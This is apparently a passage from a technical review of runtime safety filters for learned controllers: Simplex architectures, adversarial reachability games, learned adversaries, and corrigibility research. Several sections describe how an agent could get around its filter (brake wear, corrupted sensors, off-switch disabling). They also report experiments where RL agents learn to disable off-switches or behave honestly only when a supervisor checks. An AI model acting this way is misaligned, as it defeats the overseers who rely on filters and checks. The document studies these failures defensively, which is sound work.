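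*The System-Level Simplex Architecture* (2009) addresses this by moving the safety controller and the decision module to separate hardware. Its designers injected faults into the software controller and the operating system of a machine that balances a pole, and report that the design withstood them. They also applied the design to a pacemaker.

Mohan and colleagues built on that separation by putting the trusted parts on a configurable chip, apart from the main processor. The chip also timed the control code, which normally runs very regularly, and could detect an intrusion that changed the running time by as little as 0.6 microseconds. Even an attacker with full administrative rights over the main computer can only send commands to the decision module, so the physical guarantee doesn't depend on detecting the intruder. But the team had to assume that the chip is trustworthy and that only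 authorized engineers can get to it.

Separate computers add size, weight and power consumption, which some small robots can't accommodate. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, therefore put both sides on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that gives each side its own memory and devices. They treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition. The network runs under Linux on one side. The other side has the sensors, motors, monitor and backup controller, so the network can't control the motors directly. They report that the fallback prevented faults by the network on a balancing pendulum and a wheeled rover.

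The fallback policy doesn't need to be trustworthy either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proves safety while treating both controllers as black boxes. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the fallback can propose an escape path for the monitor to check. If the next proposal fails the check, the system follows the last path that passed. In this design, the monitor and its model still need to be trustworthy.

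The approach has also entered formal standards, including one from ASTM for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that learned controllers in safety-critical systems need provable protection of this kind at run time.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs a system that starts in a safe state and a filter that runs correctly in every cycle. It also takes five things as given:

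1. The model f describes the real system.
2. The failure set contains every state that must never occur.
3. The filter receives the true state.
4. Every disturbance stays within the stated bound.
5. The agent acts on the world only through the filtered action.

The proof covers every policy, but only for one model of the system, and a policy that wears down the brakes makes that model wrong. Engineers can repair the proof by adding brake wear to the state. Actions then change wear in a known way, so the induction again holds for every policy. However, the filter now needs a measurement of the wear and a rule for how it grows, each added variable makes the safe set harder to compute, and engineers can add variables only for effects they have thought of.

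Filters with incomplete failure sets can fail when combined, even if each is valid for its own list of failures. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft with one filter against hitting the ground and another against leaving its permitted airspace. If both dangers are close, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and leave the airspace in the process. Neither filter's proof allows for the other filter taking control. A policy with something to gain outside the airspace could exploit this by approaching both limits at once. To rule this out, designers need a single failure set that includes both dangers, and a safe set computed for it.

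Even with a perfect model, a filter can fail if it has the wrong position for the system. If the braking car's sensor reads 2 m too far, the filter may calculate that the car has 40 m left at 20 m/s when it has 38, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s under full braking. If the navigation system failed, the F-16's collision-avoidance filter could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers added checks that keep it from acting on bad data. The danger is greater if the untrusted agent supplies the data, for instance by interpreting the camera images. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends Simplex to perception, where the learned and safety parts cooperate. In such a design, the safety proof must explicitly account for any data that the learned part passes to the safety part.

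Even a generous disturbance bound has to cover the disturbances that actually occur. Suppose the designers allow for slopes that cut the car's braking from 5 m/s² to 4.5. At 20 m/s, the filter then reserves 44.4 m of road for stopping. On a steeper slope that leaves only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m, so if the filter starts braking 44.4 m from the wall, the car hits it at about 6.7 m/s.

The condition that the agent acts only through the filtered action is easy to overlook, because a block diagram shows no other route. The F-16's filter does not meet this condition. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list let the pilot switch the filter off and interrupt a recovery. They also keep it from engaging during landing, at very low speed or when the nose points too far above the direction of flight. These rules make sense for a trusted pilot, and the off-switch helped pilots accept the system.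 An untrusted task policy with the same controls could disable the filter or slow down until it no longer engages. A policy can also get around a filter through shared memory, network access or the people who maintain it.

The monitor can check some of these conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the learned controller keeps its authority only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold. This helps when the monitor detects a broken assumption early enough to act on it. But worn brakes may go undetected until the car brakes fully, which can be too late.

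The critics' objection therefore holds only if one of the conditions fails. A critic has to name that condition and show how the agent could benefit from its failure. Saying that the agent is smarter than the filter, or that it wants what the filter blocks, is not enough, because the induction already covers both cases. Separate hardware and trusted sensors can do much to keep software from tampering with the filter or its data. But no hardware can supply a correct model, a complete failure set or a true bound on disturbances, because these depend on what the designers know about the world in which the agent acts.

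## Treating safety as a game against an adversary

The proof in the last section assumes someone has already computed a controlled-invariant safe set. To compute one that allows for disturbances, control theorists imagine an opponent who chooses the disturbance to try to make the system fail. A controller that keeps the system safe against the best possible opponent also keeps it safe against wind, model error and anything else within the same bound. Designers can also answer the critics by letting the opponent control whatever the agent can influence outside the filter.

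### From differential games to safe sets

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of *differential games* in the 1950s, and *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) builds on his 1954 work. In a differential game, both players act at every instant instead of taking turns, and their choices together determine how the state changes. Here the controller tries to keep the system out of the failure set and the adversary tries to drive it in.

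In its plainest form this game has only two outcomes, failure or no failure, which gives a computer little to work with. Theorists therefore have the players compete over a number, the smallest safety margin g(s) that the system ever reaches. With f as the rate of change of the state, the value function V from the first section then satisfies

min { g(s) − V(s), max over u of min over d of ∇V(s) · f(s, u, d) } = 0

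Where the first term is zero, the current margin is the worst the system will reach. Everywhere else the second term is zero, so the worst margin still to come stays constant while both sides play perfectly. Equations of this kind are called Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations. Engineers call the method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability because it finds the states from which the adversary can force the system to reach failure.

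A filter works in control cycles, so it uses the step-by-step form from the first section:

V(s) = min { g(s), max over u of min over d of V(f(s, u, d)) }

It passes the task policy's action u_task if

min over d of V(f(s, u_task, d)) ≥ 0

and otherwise applies the fallback action. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, use the same equation without the minimum over d, in a filter that assists people driving in a racing simulator. Their V allows for nothing but the car's own dynamics. Adding the adversary can only lower V, and so can only shrink the safe set.

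### Why the disturbance moves last

In the equation, the maximum over u is outside the minimum over d, so the controller first chooses an action based on the current state, and the adversary picks a disturbance after seeing both the state and the action. The adversary also knows the controller's whole policy, because the safe set contains only states from which a single control policy works against every disturbance policy.

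This order is conservative. Take a drone that must dodge left or right around a pole while a gust pushes it left or right. Suppose it hits the pole whenever the gust cancels the dodge. If the drone has to commit first, the adversary always picks the gust that cancels the dodge, so the state counts as unsafe. If the drone could feel the gust first, it would always dodge the right way, and the state would be safe. A real gust doesn't depend on the command the drone is about to carry out, so the drone would get past the pole some of the time. In general,

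max over u of min over d of V(f(s, u, d)) ≤ min over d of max over u of V(f(s, u, d))

so a filter that gives the adversary the last move never accepts a state that would be unsafe under the other order.

The assumption is too strong for weather. It is more realistic when the agent behind the filter can influence the disturbance, because that agent knows what it has just proposed. If it has a copy of the filter's code, it also knows how the filter will respond.

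### What an adversary costs the braking car

Let the adversary push the braking car toward the wall with up to m metres per second squared, as a downhill slope would. Full braking then slows the car by only 5 − m, and the safe distance at speed v becomes

x ≥ v² / (2(5 − m))

| Braking the adversary can cancel (m/s²) | Braking left (m/s²) | Safe distance at 10 m/s | Highest safe speed 50 m from the wall |
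|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 m | 22.4 m/s |
| 1 | 4 | 12.5 m | 20 m/s |
| 2 | 3 | 16.7 m | 17.3 m/s |
| 3 | 2 | 25 m | 14.1 m/s |
| 4 | 1 | 50 m | 10 m/s |
| 5 | 0 | none | 0 m/s |

If an adversary can cancel all of a car's braking, no distance is safe at any positive speed, so only parked cars are safe.

The order of moves makes no difference here, because full braking is the car's best defence whatever the push, but the adversary changes which commands the filter accepts. Suppose the car is 18 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the task policy commands it to hold that speed, and the filter runs every half-second. With no adversary, the car would end the interval 13 m from the wall and need 10 m to stop, so the filter would pass the command. With an adversary that can push the car towards the wall at 1 m/s², the car could end the interval 12.9 m away at 10.5 m/s and need 13.8 m to stop, so the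 filter overrides the command.

### Putting the agent on the adversary's side

The proof in the last section covers the actions that the task policy proposes to the filter. The agent can also affect the car in ways that bypass the filter, such as by wearing down the brakes, corrupting a sensor reading or talking to the people who maintain the car. The basic game leaves out these effects unless the designers happened to make the disturbance bound wide enough to include them.

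Designers can put them in by splitting the disturbance into two parts, n for nature and w for the agent's unfiltered influence, with N and W as the bounds on each. The value function becomes

V(s) = min { g(s), max over u of min over n and w of V(f(s, u, n, w)) }

The minimum is taken over n and w together, which treats nature and the agent as a coalition that coordinates perfectly, as if the agent could cause a gust exactly when its own interference would do the most harm. This coalition is constructed from the standard game and is not a published theorem, but the induction from the last section still applies, with n and w together replacing d.

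Engineers already make robots safe around people by playing against a "virtual" human adversary, even though the real people may not be hostile. Bajcsy and Fisac, who describe this approach, warn that worst-case assumptions about people often make the robots far too cautious. The same criticism applies to the coalition. An agent that wants to arrive early doesn't want to crash, but the game assumes it will use all of its influence to cause a crash. With this assumption, designers don't need to predict the agent's motives, but the safe set is smaller.

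In the car example, the safe distance grows faster the more braking the agent can remove. Suppose slopes can cancel up to 1 m/s² of braking, so that a car travelling at 10 m/s already needs 12.5 m to stop. If the agent can also wear the brakes down by 1 m/s², the two together cancel 2 m/s² and the safe distance rises by about 4 m, to 16.7 m. If the agent can remove 2 m/s², the distance rises by about another 8 m, to 25 m, and at 3 m/s² it rises by another 25 m, to 50 m. At 4 m/s², slopes and wear can together cancel all the braking, so no distance is safe.

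Designers therefore benefit from cutting off the agent's influence wherever they can do so cheaply. Putting the monitor on a separate chip, or using a sensor that the agent can't write to, removes an item from W, so the filter no longer has to reserve road for it. Brake wear builds up slowly, so adding it to the state, the fix described in the last section, requires less reserved road than assuming the worst wear from the first day.

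### Adversaries that learn

A four-legged robot has dozens of state variables, far too many for a grid computation, so researchers use reinforcement learning to train the two players against each other. This doesn't guarantee that the trained adversary is the strongest one the bound allows.

The *ISAACS* method trains a fallback policy and a failure-seeking adversary through many rounds of simulated play, while a third network, the critic, estimates the value of the game. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac's poster on *ISAACS* adds a leaderboard that ranks the policies by playing them against one another. Like the rollout-based filter in the last section, the *ISAACS* filter checks the learned fallback by simulation. The check covers a region that contains every position the car could reach under any admissible disturbance, and the filter allows an action only if that region is free of collisions.

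Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to solve the game exactly on a grid and find a true worst-case disturbance. This made the test demanding, because the disturbance came from the exact solution rather than from the training that had produced the fallback. The filter had no violations against it and was moderately more cautious than the exact solution. Without the simulated check, the learned model mostly performed well but had some violations. The team can prove safety only for the filter with its check, not for the trained networks themselves.

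Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, built a similar two-player game into an algorithm that learns the task at the same time. They report no violations on classic control problems, while the other algorithms they tested failed often. But their opponent was learned, so the result is weaker evidence than a test against the exact worst case.

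Gameplay filters, which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues presented in 2025, simulate an adversary at run time. The filter uses a faster-than-real-time simulator to play out a match against this adversary from the current state, and bases its decision on the result. The method needs no equations describing the robot. Its decision depends on how dangerous the simulated adversary is, whereas the reachable regions in *ISAACS* cover every admissible disturbance.

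Training two networks against each other can also fail to converge, because each keeps adapting to the other's latest behavior and the pair may oscillate instead of improving. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, addressed this by fixing an order among three networks. The critic leads, the controller follows, and the disturbance responds last, with a higher learning rate so that it stays close to its best response. They prove that training converges to an equilibrium of the game if the ratio of learning rates is large enough and the networks start near that equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show how to start near an equilibrium, rule out a stronger adversary further from that equilibrium, or certify any robot as safe.

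The same team held tournaments in which every controller faced every adversary. In one, the controller had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while the adversary pushed against it. The team built one set of players on soft actor-critic, the algorithm from the filtering experiments in the last section. A baseline controller from that set won 80% of its games against the adversary it had trained with, but only 61% against the *MAGICS* adversary. The controller was the same in both cases, so its 80% was partly due to a weak opponent. But with a second learning algorithm, the baseline controller did slightly better against the *MAGICS* adversary than against its own.

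Wang and colleagues compared two controllers on a real four-legged robot. Both had trained in simulation against tugs of up to 50 newtons. When people tugged the robot from different angles, the *MAGICS* controller kept its footing, while the baseline fell under smaller tugs than the *MAGICS* controller withstood. Training against forces up to a stated limit therefore does not guarantee that a controller is safe against all forces below it. *Turning Safety into Competence* later used *MAGICS* to train the safety filters that constrain its robots as they learn to compete.

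### A smoother filter and a better-trained opponent

Filters that switch to the fallback at the last moment suffer most from errors in a learned value function, since they leave no room to correct a mistake. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combine the game with the gentler intervention of a control barrier function. They define the value of an action and a disturbance together,

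Q(s, u, d) = min { g(s), V(f(s, u, d)) }

and their filter then solves

choose u to minimize ‖u − u_task‖², subject to min over d of Q(s, u, d) ≥ β(V(s))

Here β is an increasing function that is zero at zero and never exceeds its input. It sets how much of the current margin must remain after the next step. For example, if the car is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the adversary can cancel 1 m/s², the margin V is 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 m. Holding speed for half a second could cut the margin to 1.1 m, which a switching filter would accept because it is above zero. With β(V) = 0.8V, the smoother filter requires a margin of at least 6 m, so it brakes at about 3.7 m/s².

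Oh and colleagues prove that with the exact V and Q, this filter keeps the system inside the largest safe set that the bound allows. In the key step, they show that the best fallback action never lets the worst-case value fall below V(s), so at least one action always satisfies the constraint. The filter can evaluate the constraint without equations for the robot's dynamics.

For a complex robot, neural networks replace both functions, and an adversary network replaces the minimum over d. The team trains the adversary in two stages. The first resembles *MAGICS* and produces an adversary that responds well to the one controller it trained alongside. But the filter has to evaluate actions that this controller would never take, and the researchers note that such an adversary "may be exploitable". In the second stage, they therefore train it against controllers saved at different points of several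 training runs.

To check an action, the filter uses the adversary network to predict the worst disturbance and then evaluates the outcome. If the network predicts a mild push when a violent one is possible, the filter accepts an action it should have changed. An agent that collects more reward from such actions can learn to propose them, even without any information about the adversary network.

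Another proposition covers disturbance policies close to the trained one. If no adversary with slightly different network parameters does more harm than the trained one, an action that passes against the trained adversary also passes against all of them. The proposition does not cover adversaries with quite different strategies, such as pushing the robot from behind instead of from the side.

The team tested the filter on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The adversary could push its torso at any point and in any direction with up to 50 newtons, and a trial counted as a failure if a monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. The task policy steered the robot toward the right of the map. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% without a filter, 38% with a switching filter and 100% with the new filter.

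The gap between 38% and 100% is large, but the test favoured the new filter because all three versions faced the same adversary that the new filter uses to predict the next push. Its predictions were therefore unusually good. Even against this adversary, 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent trials.

A smaller experiment shows that passing every trial does not prove a filter safe. The researchers used a pendulum, which has few enough variables that they could compute the worst disturbance for each of three filters on a grid. They then ran 20 trials per filter, starting near the edge of its supposed safe set. All three filters passed every trial, even though one relied on a barrier function that is not valid when the motor's strength is limited, as it was here.

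### Disturbances without a fixed limit

All of these games cap the disturbance at each instant and let the adversary push at the cap forever. This suits a steady disturbance such as a slope, but it handles a rare, violent gust badly, because a cap high enough to include the gust makes the filter behave as though the gust never ended. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) instead limits the adversary's total effort, so a single push can be arbitrarily strong.

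They fix a fallback policy and define J(s) as the least effort with which any disturbance could make the system fail from state s:

J(s) = minimum over all disturbances that cause failure of ∫ ℓ(d) dt

where ℓ(d) is the cost per second of applying d. The value function of the earlier games measures how close the system will come to failure, while J measures how hard someone would have to work to cause it. A robot just past an obstacle and moving away has little clearance but a high J, since only a large effort could turn it around.

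For the braking car, let the cost of a push be its size in m/s², so that total effort comes out in metres per second. The cheapest way to crash the car is a single shove at the start, when it is moving fastest. A shove that adds Δ to the speed raises the stopping distance to (v + Δ)²/10, which gives

J = √(10x) − v

for a car in the original safe set. At 10 m/s and 22.5 m from the wall, J is 5 m/s. Cancelling all of the braking for one second costs the same effort, and the car then stops after 20 m, short of the wall. A fixed cap of 5 m/s² left no safe distance at this speed, but a budget of 5 m/s needs only 22.5 m.

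The simplest filter built on J lets the task policy act while J is above a budget D and applies the fallback otherwise. As So and colleagues prove, this filter keeps the system safe against any disturbance whose total effort stays below D, provided J is finite and continuous and starts at D or more. To cause a failure, the disturbance would have to bring J from D down to zero while the fallback was in control, which by the definition of J takes an effort of at least D. The proof holds whatever the task policy does while J is above D.

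A lasting influence is a harder case for the theorem. If worn brakes reduce deceleration by 1 m/s² at every stop, each stop from 10 m/s takes 2.5 seconds and uses 2.5 m/s of effort, so two stops exhaust a budget of 5. The proof covers more cases than the theorem states, because it counts only the effort since J last fell to the threshold, and the count restarts if the car gets back above the threshold between stops. But an agent that can keep interfering during a single approach to the wall will exceed any fixed budget if it has enough time.

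The researchers train the adversary by penalizing it for every push, so it looks for the way to cause failure with the smallest total penalty instead of always pushing as hard as it can. They then train the fallback to make that smallest penalty as large as possible, retrain the adversary against the final fallback, and refine the estimate of J. One round was enough in all their experiments. They have no proof that the training converges, and they state that their guarantees apply to the exact J and don't automatically extend to the learned one.

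They compared the *LEAP-CBF* filter with learned game filters and hand-designed barrier functions in three simulated tasks, running each of these alternatives with 200 random seeds per setting. In one task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents that moved at 0.9 m/s and sometimes swerved toward it. With the game filters, the robot collided too often when the cap on the disturbance was low and made too little progress when it was high. *LEAP-CBF*, which used no cap, balanced safety and progress better than any of them. In another task, six agents had to swap places with a motor delay that none had met in training, and *LEAP-CBF* coped best as the delay grew. It also did best on a real four-legged robot that had to visit four waypoints while a small drone kept turning toward it at random.

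These tests support the claim that an effort budget imposes fewer unnecessary restrictions than a cap when disturbances are short and strong. The disturbances were noise, delays and brief swerves, and the task policies were ordinary controllers heading for a goal. None of the policies had learned to look for states where the estimate of J was wrong.

### What a trained adversary can miss

An imperfectly trained fallback makes the filter too cautious because the filter underestimates what the system can survive, while an imperfectly trained adversary makes it too permissive because it underestimates the danger. Any disturbance the adversary finds shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but failing to find a worse one, however many times it tries, doesn't show that none exists. Errors in the critic's estimates can also make the filter either too cautious or too permissive.

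Suppose the bound allows the adversary to cancel 4 m/s² of the car's braking, but in training the adversary learns to cancel only 1 m/s². At 10 m/s, the filter then accepts a distance of 12.5 m from the wall, when the true safe distance is 50 m. Against the full disturbance, a car starting from 12.5 m hits the wall at about 8.7 m/s. The training record would show no sign of this problem, because the controller won every match it played from a state the filter accepts.

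Researchers can reduce this risk by training new adversaries against the finished filter, with different starting points and more computation than the first adversary had. When the state has few enough variables, they can compare the result with a grid solution, as *ISAACS* did. For larger systems, Oh and colleagues suggest checks after training, such as statistical calibration of the learned value function or simulated matches at run time. A statistical check covers only cases like those sampled, and a new task policy may lead the system into different ones.

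### Moves and limits the game takes as given

Even an exact solution covers only the disturbances that the designers described, because the minimum over d is taken over those alone. If the car accepts software updates over a network but the model has no variable for them, the adversary in the game cannot use an update to weaken the brakes, although a real agent with network access might. The omission would not lower V, so the computed safe set would not shrink to reflect this risk.

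The other input is the bound. Bajcsy and Fisac note that in aircraft collision avoidance, engineers set it by the limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. These limits are physical, so no pilot can exceed them through skill. A bound on what an agent can do to software, sensors or people depends instead on the agent's own abilities. The proof for filtered actions requires no knowledge of the agent. Once designers add the coalition, the proof holds for every agent whose unfiltered influence stays within W, and someone has to establish that the agent in question meets that condition.

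Suppose designers assume that slopes can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s² and brake wear by another 1 m/s², so the filter reserves 16.7 m for stopping from 10 m/s. If the agent finds a driving style that wears the brakes enough to reduce braking by 2 m/s², the car needs 25 m on the steepest slope and hits the wall at about 5.8 m/s. The filter solved its game correctly, but the game did not allow for that much brake wear. Designers can widen W to include a 2 m/s² loss from wear, but they have no better reason to trust that limit unless something the agent cannot influence enforces it, such as a mechanic who replaces the brake pads before they wear that far.

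## Training agents that have no reason to evade the filter

Solving a game against the agent prepares the filter for the worst the agent could do. Some AI safety researchers object that designers should not build an agent that looks for gaps. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns this into a design rule for advanced AI: the human operators and the AI should never come into conflict. For example, the designers of an AI with an off-switch should ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist before they ask how to guard it.

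### The containment shell

The argument treats an AI as a search through possible plans for one that achieves its goal. Designers who rely on a disconnected computer to keep an AI off the internet are running a search for ways onto the internet and hoping it finds none. The search may cover kinds of plan they never imagined. Arbital gives the example of an AI that sends phone signals by timing its memory accesses, but says the real danger is the plans nobody has thought to write down. The designers wrote the code that runs the search, so they could have chosen not to run it.

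Developers can follow this principle and still use barriers. A nuclear power plant has a concrete containment shell in case the core melts down, but its operators still work to prevent a meltdown. Similarly, developers should disconnect an unfinished AI from the internet and also design it as if it might get a connection at any moment. If it does try to escape, they should be surprised and find out which of their assumptions failed.

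A safety filter built on this principle would be a fallback, and repeated overrides would warn that something was wrong with the policy's training, even if the filter stopped it every time. In ordinary use, overrides are routine, and the braking car's filter might step in on every trip. Robot operators could not treat every override as a sign of bad training, because filters also correct for gusts and clumsy steering.

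Arbital calls the implementation of the principle a major open problem and uses a shutdown button to show why. The AI has to want the button to exist, and to want an orderly suspension once someone presses it. It must also have no wish to influence whether the operators press it. Adding these wishes one at a time fails:

- An AI that wants the button to exist may still want nobody to press it.
- An AI that wants the button pressed whenever the operators want it pressed may try to change what the operators want.
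- An AI that wants to shut down after a press may first build another agent to finish its task.

This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, here within the AI's own goals. Even an AI designed never to think about the button will tend to discover it if the AI looks for the best explanation of what it observes, because the button is part of the world.

Two recent proposals try to remove such incentives mathematically by making agents *corrigible*, meaning that they accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) models an assistant that can disable its off-switch and act, wait for a human's decision, or shut itself down. The proposal penalizes any first move that permanently removes future options, so that the assistant has no incentive to prevent a shutdown or to cause one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lets an agent reject updates to its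 goal that arrive through a designated channel. Each action earns the reward expected if the agent rejected those updates, whether or not it does, so the agent gains nothing by going out of its way to keep them from arriving.

### Learning when a supervisor changes the action

Most task policies for robots come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without a goal of this kind. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what such learning does when something overrides the agent. They add one element to the standard decision process:

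P_A(a | π, s) = probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π

Without a supervisor, P_A equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy itself chooses action a in state s. P_A can describe the effect of a safety filter, a damaged motor, or a human with an off-switch. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's network before letting the agent act.

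An agent can avoid overrides by steering toward states where the overrides are less restrictive, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off-switch. Langlois and Everitt call an incentive to do this an *adversarial state incentive*. The agent can also change its choices, or its own structure, so that the supervisor doesn't intervene, and they call an incentive to do that an *adversarial policy incentive*. An agent with a flawed safety filter could drive to places where the filter's model is wrong or propose unsafe actions that the filter accepts.

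Whether an agent has these incentives depends on its learning algorithm. Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each step they move it toward

reward received + γ · (value of the next state)

with γ as the discount factor. They differ in how they calculate the value of the next state:

- *Q-learning* uses the highest Q of any action there, even one the supervisor would block.
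- *Virtual Sarsa* uses the Q of an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the Q of the action that was in fact executed.
- *Evolution strategies* keep no such table. They try out variants of the whole policy and favour those that collect the most reward.

Suppose a robot can take a direct route for a reward of 10, but a supervisor stops it on that route half the time, leaving it with nothing. It can also make a detour to disable the off-switch first, which guarantees a reward of 8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa assign the direct route a value of 10 because they calculate values as if the robot will be free to continue, so a robot trained with either one leaves the switch alone. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies assign that route its average result of 5, so a robot trained with either one disables the switch.

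Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without a supervisor. The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A filter that always blocks an action in some state violates this condition, so the algorithm gets no data on the reward the action would have produced. The policy's proposals in that state then depend on the algorithm's initial estimates.

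The result also requires the algorithm to record the action that was executed. If it instead records the action the agent proposed, it treats an override as part of the environment, like friction, and even Q-learning adapts to it. The filtered decision process of Oh and colleagues records proposed actions. *FAITH* also trains its task policy with the filter in place and no safety term in the reward, so that the policy adapts to interventions. Whether an agent ignores its filter or adapts to it therefore depends partly on its designers' choices.

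### The agent that behaved well in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a small problem about oversight. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. It receives 0 for completing the task honestly in simulation and 2 for doing so in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns it 1 more in either place. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

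Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the problem.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
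| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes honestly | Completes honestly | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well whenever the supervisor is checking. The algorithm does this without representing deception, because it keeps policies that get more reward, and those that passed the check got more. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best ones to have, because their constant failed attempts show the overseer that the reward is flawed.

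They also ran two grid-world tasks. In one, a supervisor might interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off-switch, and only Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, because an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to its ability to act.

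If training ignores the filter's overrides, the agent has no incentive to defeat the filter, but the filter's gaps remain. For example, a car can still hit a wall if its brakes are more worn than the filter assumes, even if its policy has learned nothing about the filter.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a causal diagram and concludes that an agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about how its decisions will be overridden. This suggests that better reward maximizers will tend to adapt to their filters, unless their designers choose an algorithm that prevents it. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies drones that an operator can briefly take over, and describes research on modified actions as the closest formal model of its problem.

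### What a policy learns from being overridden

A learner behind a filter gets less information than it would without one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analysed filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The braking car at 42 m and 20 m/s must brake at 3.95 m/s² or harder to be safe, so such a filter turns every weaker command into braking at 3.95 m/s². Holding speed and accelerating hard then lead to the same next state and the same reward, and the learner gets no signal that holding speed was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing* and show that it can leave a policy stuck on unsafe proposals even when the best action is safe.

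The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

With w = 1, the car's policy loses 0.9 for braking at 3 m/s², 15.6 for holding its speed and 63.2 for accelerating at 4 m/s². The penalty shrinks as the action gets closer to the safe range, so training now pushes the policy toward that range. Markgraf and colleagues note that earlier studies often found better performance with this kind of penalty than with a constant penalty or none.

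The penalty applies only to actions that the filter corrects, though, so an unsafe action in a gap goes unpenalized. The penalty doesn't change the ranking of accepted actions, so it can't make an action in a gap more rewarding than a safe accepted one. But it does push the policy from blocked actions toward nearby accepted ones, some of which may lie in a gap.

Policies can also come to rely on the filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested each with the filter on and off. In one version of the two-dimensional docking task, agents trained behind a filter without penalties succeeded 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. When training included a penalty for each intervention, the figures were 73% and 46%. The pendulum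 agents did equally well with and without the filter. Whether an agent became dependent on the filter varied with the random seed.

These docking agents fail the containment-shell test because they work only while the shell is in place. The general reason, given in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), is that the guarantee applies to the filtered action and not to the policy alone, so a robot trained with a filter has to keep it when deployed.

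### A touchdown game between robots

*Turning Safety into Competence*, from September 2026, treats this dependence as an advantage. Its method, Safety to Competence, trains a filter first and then trains the task policy with that filter in place. The robot keeps the same filter after training. The researchers tested the method in a simulated game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot starts at one end and tries to reach its opponent's touchdown line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

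The accompanying theorem extends the result of Oh and colleagues from one agent to two opponents. If both players have perfect filters, a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, in which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. For the proof, suppose a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged, so the player would also gain by switching in the filtered game, which contradicts the equilibrium.

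The paper calls such a policy "non-exploitable", meaning that an opponent who targets its weaknesses cannot push its result below the value of the game. The term does not refer to whether the policy exploits its own filter, a possibility the theorem rules out by assuming perfect filters. The researchers leave open what guarantees hold with imperfect ones.

The researchers compared Safety to Competence with eight baselines. Four were standard methods that train one policy for both safety and winning, and the other four were the same policies with the filter added only at deployment. In a round-robin tournament, Safety to Competence won 76.5% of its games and had no safety violations in 90.0%. The best baseline won 56.0% of its games.

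Adding the filter to the baselines after training raised their safe rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4. The researchers explain that these policies had not learned to work with a filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and being interrupted. Adding the filter did more harm in a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended. The win rate of the strongest baseline, which was trained with episodes that ended at a violation, fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, while its safe rate stayed at about 69%.

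The robot also played this second game against a person, ten times as the attacker and ten as the defender. It succeeded in 70% of trials in each role, and stayed safe in 80% as the attacker and 90% as the defender. With so few trials, these figures could easily be off by 20 percentage points or more.

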